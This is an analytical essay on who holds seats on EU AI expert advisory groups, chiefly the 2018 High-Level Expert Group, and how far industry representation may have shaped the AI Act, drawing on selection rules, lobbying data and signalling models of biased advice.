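# Who gets seats on AI expert advisory groups and how that shapes the rules

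## What AI expert groups are and where they stand in lawmaking

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes European Union law, appointed 52 people to advise it on artificial intelligence. Close to half of them came from companies or business associations. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* listed Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW and Bayer among the employers, along with academics, the digital rights group Access Now and the trade union confederation ETUC. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Critics doubt that the companies were neutral advisers. The article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* raised questions about the "outsize influence of business interests" on EU policy.

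Some of the criticism came from inside the group. In *AI at the service of society*, the philosopher and group member Thomas Metzinger (2019) called its ethics guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" nearly three weeks before they came out. The statistician Olle Haggstrom (2019) had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text. He agreed with Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the day after the guidelines were released.

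A year later, after the Commission had published a white paper setting out what it might propose as law, Metzinger made a conflicting complaint. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, which he wrote with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna and fellow member of the group, asked whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. The English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, opens with the charge that the Commission "failed to listen to its own experts". Both complaints may be partly true, since officials can adopt the parts of a report that suit industry and drop the rest. But if the Commission largely set the group's advice aside, the number of industry seats explains little about the AI Act.

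The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into expert groups in July 2024. In its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, the European Commission wrote that such groups "do not take any binding decisions" and that its departments remain fully independent in judging the groups' advice. But on its web page about the 2018 group, it calls the group's work "central to the development of the Commission's approach" to AI.

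### What an expert group is

An expert group is a body that a government or the European Commission sets up to give it non-binding advice. The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) in 2018, and it worked until July 2020. Such groups were common, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that its public register held around 660 groups and 460 sub-groups.

The European Commission's decision *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) governs all of these groups. It gives the Commission control over nearly every stage of the process. Commission departments write a group's mandate and either name the chair or let the members elect one. The group acts when a department asks it to, or when its chair asks and the department agrees. Members should in principle adopt their opinions by consensus. If they vote,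 a simple majority decides, and members who voted against or abstained may attach a note explaining why.

The decision also sorts members by whom they speak for. Type A members serve in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. Type B members are also individuals, but they represent an interest shared by several organisations and may not speak for any single one of them. Type C members are organisations, which choose their own representatives. Type D members are member state authorities, and Type E members are other public bodies, such as EU agencies, international organisations or the authorities of non-EU countries. Only Type A members must declare their interests, on a form that the Commission publishes. The reasoning is that all other members openly represent an interest or an authority.

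A person's job is therefore a poor guide to the kind of seat they hold. Metzinger was a professor at the University of Mainz, but in the HLEG he represented the European University Association and its 850 universities. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, was an institutional member and sent Lorena Jaume-Palasí as its representative. The type letter does not identify industry seats either, because Type C covers carmakers, charities, trade unions, universities and law firms, so counting industry's seats requires checking who holds each one. An industry seat, in the narrow sense, belongs to a company or a business association. A civil society seat belongs to a trade union or to a consumer, rights or other public-interest organisation, and public agencies do not count as civil society. In 2022, the commissioner Thierry Breton told Parliament that, by the Commission's own count, 23 of the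 final 50 HLEG members came from industry (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*).

### From advice to law

The HLEG's tasks included helping to prepare legislative proposals and policy initiatives, according to its entry in the Commission's register, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) that the Commission nevertheless envisaged no new regulation at the time, and that the EU's data protection regulation had only just begun to apply. The group first produced ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and a set of 33 policy and investment recommendations. In its second year it added a self-assessment checklist for developers and a paper on three sectors, including healthcare.

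The white paper followed in February 2020. Smuha attributes the Commission's change of course to gaps in existing law that the HLEG had pointed out, demands from civil society organisations for binding duties, and some companies' desire for legal certainty. On her account, part of industry was asking for a regulation, and the later dispute was about what it should contain.

The Commission wrote its proposal only after the white paper and a public consultation on it. Critics of expert groups worry most about this stage. When the Commission revised its rules on expert groups in 2016, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament wrote that expert advice "shapes the very first drafts of EU laws" (*European Commission reforms Expert Groups*, 2016). The HLEG's mandate ended nine months before the AI Act proposal appeared, so the group could have influenced the proposal only indirectly, through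 texts it had already delivered and officials who had worked with it.

Once the Commission has published a proposal, it goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each settles its own position, and the two then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help. Expert groups have no part in this stage. The 2016 rules limit them to four tasks: advising on proposals and policy initiatives, on delegated acts (rules by which the Commission supplements or adjusts a law within limits the law sets), on carrying out existing law, and on early drafts of implementing acts, which lay down how to apply a law uniformly. A company with a seat on a group can still lobby members of Parliament, but only on its own behalf, like any other company.

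Parliament and Council can change the Commission's proposals a great deal. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Smuha explains that the EU added them because generative AI spread after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The HLEG had closed more than two years before that launch. Parliament also sought changes to the AI omnibus, the package of amendments that delays and narrows parts of the Act. It voted by 569 to 45 for a position that put fixed dates into the Commission's proposal and called for a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

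Recital 7 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) calls for the rules on high-risk systems to take the HLEG's ethics guidelines into account. A recital explains the purpose of a law and imposes no duty of its own. The mention therefore proves that lawmakers knew about the guidelines, but they may not have followed them.

Advisers again have a role after the Act is adopted. The Commission issues guidelines on how to interpret it, such as those of February 2025 on banned practices, which are non-binding according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission also asks the European standards bodies for harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The drafters of these standards are not a Commission expert group,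 but the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum, a stakeholder body required by the Act, when preparing a request for standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Forum has 174 members, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests (European Commission, *Article 67*). A separate Scientific Panel of independent experts advises on general-purpose models.

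Advice at this late stage can still affect the substance of the law. The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that limit certain requirements for AI in products where EU product law already protects people at least as well. Those acts will work as partial exemptions, and expert groups may advise on them in meetings that officials from Parliament and the Council attend.

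The dates of the legislative steps below come from European Sources Online and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. The source for the HLEG's appointment is the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission announces the 52 members of the HLEG, chosen from nearly 500 applicants |
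| 8 April 2019 | The HLEG's ethics guidelines come out |
| June 2019 | The HLEG presents its policy and investment recommendations |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes its white paper on AI |
| July 2020 | The HLEG's mandate ends |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
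| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the members of the Advisory Forum |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI omnibus enters into force |

### What the AI Act regulates

According to the European Commission, the AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. A system's level determines how much its maker has to do.

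Article 5 prohibits the practices at the top, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal traits. The Commission now counts nine such practices. The omnibus added the ninth, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and set that ban to apply from 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, are legal only if they meet detailed requirements. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a medical device or a toy, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as recruitment is. Smuha notes that the EU can update the annexes that define this category over time, unlike the list of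 bans. Adding the ninth ban required a new regulation.

The third level carries transparency duties. For example, a company that offers a chatbot has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, counts as minimal risk and gets no new rules. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU fall into this last group.

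General-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT, fall outside these risk levels because nobody can say in advance what people will use them for. Providers must document the model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

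A company can gain from this structure if its product is placed on a lower level, or if an exemption takes the product, its user or its purpose out of rules that would otherwise apply. Even the ban on police using live facial recognition in public places has some limited exceptions. Companies can also gain from delay. The omnibus entered into force six days before most of the Act was due to apply, and it moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reasons include late standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

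### The kinds of evidence

Very different kinds of evidence bear on whether seats on expert groups affected these outcomes. Political scientists have theories of how a seat could lead to influence, and methods for testing them. The Commission's selection records contain its reasons for appointing members, and seat counts measure industry's representation, though the totals depend on who counts as industry. Former members have described what happened in the HLEG's meetings. The group's reports can be compared with the white paper, the proposal and the final Act, requirement by requirement and exemption by exemption. Contrasting cases include an EU expert group on liability, the bodies that drafted the code of practice and the standards, and national governments' advisory groups. Statistical studies of advisory committees cover many more cases than exist in AI policy.

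## How seats could change rules, and what would prove it

Because expert groups only advise, a seat can affect the rules only through the officials who read the advice.

### How a seat could matter

Officials who draft AI rules usually know less about the technology than the companies that build it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules require, and that firms such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson opposes most technology-specific legislation, so this argument suits his case, but there are other signs of the knowledge gap. US state committees on AI "struggled to define AI itself", according to *Regulating AI* (2026), and in one of them 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry. An adviser who explains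 a system to officials also chooses which risks and costs to mention. Officials may then adopt a company's definition because nobody offered them another.

Advisers can also affect which questions officials take up. Political scientists call this the second face of power, the first being influence over the final decision. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a researcher who sees a directive pass with hardly any lobbying could wrongly conclude that interest groups had no effect. They may have shaped the text before the Commission approved it, and so had no reason to lobby afterwards. For AI, an early question was whether the EU needed a new law or could rely on voluntary guidelines. The HLEG spent much of its first year writing guidelines, which may have made them look like the natural answer, although the Commission had set that task.

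When a group works by consensus, a few determined members can keep out a sentence that most of the group wants. Members of the HLEG say this happened to its "red lines", uses of AI that some of them wanted to rule out. Two company representatives can block a consensus almost as well as twenty, so the extra seats matter mainly if the group votes.

Finally, a group can lend a text its approval. When professors, trade unions and consumer organisations have signed a text alongside companies, officials can present it as the shared view of everyone affected. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh raised this concern when they asked whether the HLEG's ethicists had been a fig leaf. A group made up only of companies could not give that approval, so adding civil society seats could make a text more persuasive even if its wording stayed the same.

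### Why a seat may change little

The officials who receive the advice also choose the advisers. Suppose officials who already want light rules appoint people who agree with them, and the group then recommends light rules. The membership list would predict the proposal, even though the officials would have written the same text without the group. Even the members' level of expertise may reflect what the officials wanted. *Advice and Competence* (2025) presents a theory in which leaders sometimes prefer advisers of limited competence, because they face a trade-off between how often they get advice and how informative it is.

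Officials can also ignore the advice they hear. The Commission's assurance to the Ombudsman that they can is weak evidence, because officials have reason to deny outside influence even when it exists. The complaint by Metzinger and Coeckelbergh is stronger evidence, because they had no reason to deny it.

Companies also have other ways to reach lawmakers. The digital industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which reports a study by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, the industry spent €97 million. A company with a large lobbying budget can seek meetings with commissioners, members of Parliament and national ministries. If the company later gets the exemption it wanted,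 its seat on an expert group may have played no part.

### What officials can learn from an interested adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard economic model of the information route. In the model, one adviser who knows the facts sends a message to one decision maker who does not. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the decision maker cannot check it.

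We can apply it to AI rules by measuring leniency on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no rules). The right degree of leniency for a product, called the state, depends on how risky the product is. The official knows only that the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A company knows the state exactly, but wants a rule that is more lenient than the right one by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. The official's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the state. The company's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the one it wants, which is the state plus *b*.

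The company cannot credibly report the exact number. If the official believed every report, the company would add *b* each time, and the official would learn to discount what it said. The company can credibly reveal only which of several intervals the state lies in, and the official then picks the midpoint. At each boundary between two intervals, the company must be indifferent between the rules the official would pick for them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each interval must then be 4*b* longer than the one before it. With *N* intervals, the first has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*. That length must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

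When *b* = 0.1, two messages are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is above 1. The cut between the two messages falls at (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. When the state is below 0.3, the company in effect says "be strict" and the official chooses 0.15. Otherwise it says "be lenient" and the official chooses 0.65. At the cut, the company would like a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of the official's two choices.

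The official's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, which here is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice, the official would always choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. So the adviser, despite a known bias, removes more than 60 percent of the loss. The table gives results for other biases, using the formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026).

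| Adviser's bias *b* | Distinguishable messages | Official's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

Biased advice still informs the official because the company does not want the official to get the rule badly wrong. If the state is 0.2, the company's favourite rule is 0.3. Saying "be lenient" would produce a rule of 0.65, which is too lenient even for the company, so it tells the truth. The official learns more when the company concedes that a product needs strict rules, which narrows the state to a range 0.3 wide, than when it recommends leniency, which leaves a range 0.7 wide.

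In the model, the company's bias makes the rules less accurate but no more lenient on average. With *b* = 0.1, the official chooses 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 percent, which averages 0.5, the same as with no advice. That result depends on the official knowing the bias. An official who took the same company for a neutral expert would follow its exaggerated reports, and nearly every rule would come out 0.1 too lenient. The danger is greatest when officials do not know about an interest, which is a good reason to make personal-capacity members declare theirs.

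Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in one of the original proofs but confirmed the theorem. The model describes people's behavior only roughly. In laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people share less information as interests diverge, as the model predicts, but they often share more than it allows. The model also permits an outcome in which the adviser's statements carry no information and the official ignores them. Real companies can sometimes back up a claim with test results or documents, which the model rules out.

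An adviser's bias can also change. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who gains from running a larger division. She wants to expand more than headquarters does, and the gap widens when demand looks strong. Her reports about local suppliers therefore become less credible when the market outlook improves, even though the outlook has no bearing on the suppliers. By the same reasoning, officials should expect to learn less from an AI company about a product's risks as the product becomes more profitable.

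### Two advisers who want different things

Officials who can choose only one adviser learn most from the one whose aims are closest to their own. This makes the selection problem harder to interpret, because officials who appoint like-minded people may just want better information.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the model to two experts who both know the state and speak publicly in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing, and the decision maker does best to consult only the less biased one. In the paper's example, the two biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Consulting only the less biased expert gives an expected loss of 0.0083. If both speak and both messages affect the decision, the loss is at least 0.0247, about three times as high, because the more biased expert's presence makes the other less precise.

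Experts with opposed biases can do much better. Suppose a consumer organisation, which wants stricter rules than the official does, speaks first, and a company with a bias of 0.1 speaks second. The official follows the consumer organisation's number unless the company names one at least 0.2 higher, and then follows the company's.

If the state is 0.5, the consumer organisation does best to say so. The company would prefer 0.6. It could object and get 0.7, but 0.7 is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is, so it gains nothing and agrees. If the consumer organisation said 0.4 to get a stricter rule, the company would object and get its ideal of 0.6, which is worse for the consumer organisation than the 0.5 it gets by telling the truth. This works for every state below 0.8. Above that, an objection would have to lead to a rule beyond the end of the scale, so the official learns only that the state is above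 0.8. The expected loss falls to about 0.0007, against 0.031 with the company alone.

The consumer organisation's bias can be any size, but the more moderate expert has to speak second. If both experts are extremists, which in this model means a bias of at least 0.5 in either direction, the official learns nothing.

For expert groups, this suggests that counting seats is a poor way to measure balance. A group with twenty companies and one well-informed opponent could tell officials more than a group with five companies and no opponent. But the opponent has to know the facts, and a consumer organisation often cannot examine how a company's product works. Krishna and Morgan also assume that both experts know exactly the same things. A carmaker and a search company know different things, so a second company may well be worth hearing. They leave open whether adding more experts would help further.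 In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran a laboratory test with several advisers. The advisers exaggerated, and receivers usually got only part of the information, even though full disclosure was possible in theory.

The model covers disagreements about facts. Members of an AI group also disagree about values, such as whether police should ever use live facial recognition, and an official cannot settle those disagreements by questioning the members, however skillfully.

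### Three ways to measure influence

Dür defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and groups the ways of measuring it into three types.

Process tracing follows one decision step by step through documents and interviews. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles showed that the industrialists had access to the decision-makers, that their ideas appeared in the decisions, and that the timing was consistent with influence.

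This method tends to understate influence. If a company made its case in a private meeting that left no record, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and concludes that the company had no influence. The people who could fill the gap are unreliable, since lobbyists like to claim success and officials like to deny being lobbied. Even with good evidence, researchers can disagree about what counts as influence. An association of oil companies strongly opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and fought it off, but the case study rated the association as not very influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks that a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could easily arise over the AI Act, where the wording of a technical annex can decide whether a product is high-risk.

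A simpler method is to survey participants about their own influence or other people's, or to ask outside experts. Their answers can cover every channel of influence, including ones that leave no documents, but they are impressions. On EU trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Testimony from HLEG members has the same weakness, because members who lost an argument may overstate the winners' power, and members who won may prefer to keep quiet about it.

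The third method, preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each party asked for. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, writes that the field has recently converged on it. Researchers can apply it to many decisions at once, and it can detect influence that nobody observed. But a company can get what it wanted without having caused the outcome. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The study interprets this as structural power, meaning that governments look after economically important interests without being asked. If so, Google could have got much of what it wanted from the AI Act without a seat on any group.

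*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success change depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, the situation that would continue if no new law passed. If a company wanted no AI law, expected a strict one and got a moderate one, it lost compared with existing law but won compared with what it expected. Stated positions can also mislead, because a company may ask for more than it expects to get. A simple count of wins treats all issues alike, so a company that loses on four minor points and wins the one exemption it cares about scores only 20 percent.

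Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi did something similar in *Lobbying Influence* (2021). Using a survey of 312 participants in Swiss energy policy, they compared preference attainment with stakeholders' influence as perceived by themselves and by others. Combining methods does not show which result to believe when the results conflict.

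### Predicting the rules and causing them

Critics of industry seats usually mean that a group's make-up causes the rules, so that a different set of members would have led to a different law. But most of the available evidence is about whether the make-up predicts the rules, meaning that someone could have guessed the law's contents from the membership list alone.

Nobody can rerun the HLEG with fewer companies, so the closest substitute is to compare the advice that groups with different members gave on similar questions. If a group with many companies and a group with hardly any recommend much the same thing, membership probably had little effect on the advice. If their recommendations differ, membership is one possible reason, but the groups may also have had different mandates, worked at different times or answered to officials who wanted different things.

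That comparison covers only the advice. To connect the advice with the law, one can check whether disputes among members were settled the same way in the legislation. Points everyone agreed on do not help, because the law might well have included them whoever held the seats. If companies won an argument in the group but lost it in the law, their seats did not decide that point. If they won both times, the seats may have helped, but so may their lobbying of Parliament and the Council. The test is therefore better at ruling influence out than at proving it. Statistical studies of advisory committees can go further by looking at many cases at once.

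Stronger evidence that advice shapes the rules would be a case where officials held one view, the group advised another, and the officials changed their minds. The officials' choice of like-minded advisers could not explain such a change. The Commission's decision to regulate AI at all may be such a case, although the HLEG's work was only one of three causes Smuha gives.

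## How members are chosen

The selection rules for Commission expert groups mostly allow officials to fill a group with like-minded people. Officials have to advertise most seats, but they choose the members themselves, and no rule caps the number of seats that companies may hold.

### Where the 2016 rules came from

The European Commission opened a public register of its expert groups in October 2005 and wrote new general rules for them in 2010, according to its 2016 revision of those rules. The 2010 rules had no legal force. In 2014 Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the system and invited public comments. The Ombudsman's 2017 decision closing the inquiry describes the main complaints. Many contributors thought corporate interests held too many seats. They also objected that the Commission had no effective way to check whether experts who sat as independent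 individuals had conflicts of interest.

Members of the European Parliament wanted similar changes and could press for them because Parliament helps set the Commission's budget. The Greens/EFA group wrote that its lead members on Parliament's two budget committees had "fought hard for improvements".

The new rules of May 2016 met most of O'Reilly's requests. They were a binding decision that made public calls the normal way to fill seats and introduced a conflict-of-interest check for independent experts. Companies, associations and campaign groups had to join the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists, before they could sit on a group.

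O'Reilly got much less of what she wanted on balanced membership. She asked for a rule requiring every group to be balanced, except in justified cases. If the Commission could not find a balanced set of members, she thought it should consider changing the group's task, shrinking the group or not setting it up. The Commission replied that public calls already give everyone an equal opportunity, and that her proposal would cut it off from expertise it needed. It kept the old wording, under which departments aim for balance "as far as possible".

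Not everyone can afford to take part, even when an open call gives everyone the same chance to apply. Under the 2016 decision, the European Commission may reimburse members' travel and subsistence but normally pays no fee. In exceptional cases it can pay up to €450 a day, but only to members who sit in a personal capacity. A consumer organisation therefore has to cover the salary of anyone it sends, which a large company can do far more easily. O'Reilly mentioned public funding for poorer organisations as a possible remedy, but she considered it largely a political question.

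In her view, a group is balanced if its members bring the kinds of expertise its task requires. Their numbers need not be equal, so a group could be half industry and still be balanced. She regretted that the Commission never explained what it meant by the word. Campaigners judged the reform by a stricter standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) complained that the changes "leave big business unchallenged in dominating the groups". The same disagreement came up later over the HLEG, when the Commission pointed to the group's task and critics counted its seats.

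### Calls and conflict checks

To fill a group, officials publish a call on the register, open for at least four weeks. The call must state what expertise they want and, where relevant, which interests members should represent. Officials then weigh expertise, geography and the range of interests, taking into account the group's task and the response to the call. They can therefore justify an uneven membership if hundreds of companies apply but only a few consumer organisations do. The only numerical target for a group's make-up is a medium-term aim of at least 40 percent men and 40 percent women.

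Officials may depart from these steps for "overriding priorities or cases of urgency". If they decide a call is unsuitable for a particular group, they must choose members by objective criteria and publish those criteria on the register.

The conflict-of-interest check covers only people who apply to sit in a personal capacity, and they must declare their interests when they apply. Officials, normally from the unit that runs the group, then consider how large each interest is and whether it is likely to affect the person's advice. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, keep the person out of certain discussions or votes, or appoint the person to represent an interest that several organisations share, rather than in a personal capacity.

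A professor whose research Google funds therefore faces the check when sitting as an independent expert, while a Google employee representing the company does not. The check may reveal hidden interests, but it does not limit how many members have open commercial interests. It also relies on officials to judge people their own unit may want in the group. The main outside control is the Commission's duty to publish the forms.

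### The selection of the HLEG

The HLEG's members applied to DG CNECT, the European Commission department for digital policy. The Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* provided for up to 30 members and a reserve list of up to 30 more people, who could replace members or join sub-groups. Applications closed on 9 April 2018. The head of DG CNECT would appoint the members, and the department would appoint the chair on the group's recommendation.

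Nearly 500 people and organisations applied, and DG CNECT appointed 52. The call was for 30 members and allowed the department to add public bodies, but there were only a handful of those. Most of the extra seats went to companies, academics and other applicants whom the department could have turned down.

The published criteria were broad. Applicants needed experience in AI or a related field, and the call listed fields including commerce, law, philosophy, labour economics and the arts. Nearly all had to speak good English. People applying in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, people applying to represent a shared interest had to show that they could do so, and organisations had to propose suitably experienced and senior representatives. DG CNECT would then aim for balance "as far as possible". The call named consumer organisations, trade unions and religious organisations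 among the possible members but reserved no seats for any of them.

The call listed the selection criteria, so Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in the group, was not quite right when he complained in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that "we don't even know the criteria". But outsiders could not see how officials had weighed the criteria, which were so broad that the choice of members depended almost entirely on that weighing. ETUC got in only after one of its member unions gave up a seat.

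The same article reports that, according to internal documents, the EU first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate representatives. It does not give the planned numbers or explain the change. Officials may have yielded to companies or found their applications stronger. Either way, the documents are evidence that the group's task did not dictate its final make-up, because the officials who made the earlier plan presumably had much the same task in mind.

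The Commission defended its choice of members mainly by pointing to the group's task. In his answer to Parliament in January 2022, Breton said that the group had to write investment recommendations as well as ethics guidelines, and that even the guidelines covered many subjects besides ethics. The Commission therefore wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors, which required "a sufficient number of companies". When members left, it tried to replace them with similar people from the reserve list, which would have roughly preserved the original mix.

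The first part of this defence is reasonable, because a carmaker and a bank use AI in different ways and a group advising on investment needs to hear from both. But the same argument applies to the people AI affects. Patients, job applicants, warehouse workers and migrants face different risks, and by Breton's count six civil society members had to speak for all of them. The Commission could also have set up separate groups for ethics and investment, each with members suited to its task.

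The Commission's handling of the declarations of interest is harder to defend. It refused a request, made for the article, to see the independent experts' forms because they contained personal data. Yet the 2016 decision requires it to publish these forms. Breton told Parliament that officials had scrutinised them, but nobody outside the Commission can judge how well they did so without seeing the forms.

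The question matters because many AI academics have financial ties to the industry. According to the article, at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives worked at institutions with funding links to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory that the philosopher Luciano Floridi led, and Google funded a chair that the economist Andrea Renda held at the College of Europe. Both men said the money had not influenced them. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, suggested that funding may not change anyone's opinion, but that critics of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies pay for. If he is right, officials who recruit from AI departments will find more people friendly to the industry, even if they all fill in the form honestly and correctly.

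The call kept the usual rule that members decide by consensus, or by majority vote if they cannot agree. DG CNECT gave industry 23 of the final 50 seats, so companies would have needed the votes of three other members to win a majority. The other 27 members could have outvoted them by voting together.

### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

Parliament and the Council set a stricter rule for the AI Act's Advisory Forum than the Commission had set for its own groups. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small and large companies. Five bodies also have permanent seats, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu: the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards organisations. The standards organisations' seats reflect the Forum's role in advising the Commission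 on requests for AI standards. The European Ombudsman says these standards should be drafted more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission still chooses the other members. It announced them on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* and said it had also aimed for a balance of gender, geography and expertise.

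| | HLEG | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 500 | more than 700 |
| Members appointed | 52 | 174 |
| Applications per seat | about 10 | about 4 |
| Time from end of call to announcement | about nine weeks | about nine months |
| Balance of interests | sought "as far as possible" | required by law |
| Chair | appointed by DG CNECT on the group's recommendation | two co-chairs elected by the members |

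The stricter rule did not produce equal numbers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a member in the Forum, counted 36 registered non-profit organisations among the 174 members, only a fifth of the seats (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). Neither the Act nor the 2016 decision defines balance, so the Commission can answer that universities also count as non-commercial.

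The delay may have mattered as much as the selection. The call closed in September 2025. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to the head of the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) says the signatories had asked about the timetable several times without getting a sufficient answer. Meanwhile, the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems, and the EU negotiated the AI omnibus. The Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it became law eight weeks after the Forum was appointed. If officials had worked as fast as they did in 2018, the Forum could have been in place around the time of the proposal.

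The Forum might not have changed anything. It writes opinions at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, so the Commission could have chosen not to ask. But the letter's signatories argue that civil society organisations lose out without a Forum, because influencing the AI Office informally takes contacts, inside knowledge and a presence in Brussels, which many such organisations lack. Siemens or Google can get a meeting without a seat on the Forum. Some signatories presumably hoped for seats, so they had their own interest in saying this, but the difference in resources is real. According to ECNL, the Forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs in July.

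The Scientific Panel's 60 members, who advise on general-purpose AI models, are supposed to be independent rather than to balance one another. Article 68 of the AI Act requires each of them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to publish a declaration of interests. It also requires geographical and gender balance, but not balance between companies and civil society, because no member is meant to represent either.

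This rules out the most obvious kind of industry seat. But the Commission looked for people with experience in industry, and former employees may keep the views, friends and sometimes the shares they acquired there. The wording also leaves room for dispute about professors whose laboratories take money from a provider. Such funding was the main worry about the HLEG's independent experts, but this time outsiders have a legal right to see the declarations.

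### An adviser appointed without a call

All of these rules concern groups. A commissioner can also appoint an individual as a special adviser, and the 2016 decision does not apply to these appointments. There were about 40 special advisers in 2016, each attached directly to a commissioner, according to EUbusiness' *EU advisers under scrutiny* (2016). That year O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into how the Commission checked them for conflicts of interest. A year earlier, she had found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised its president.

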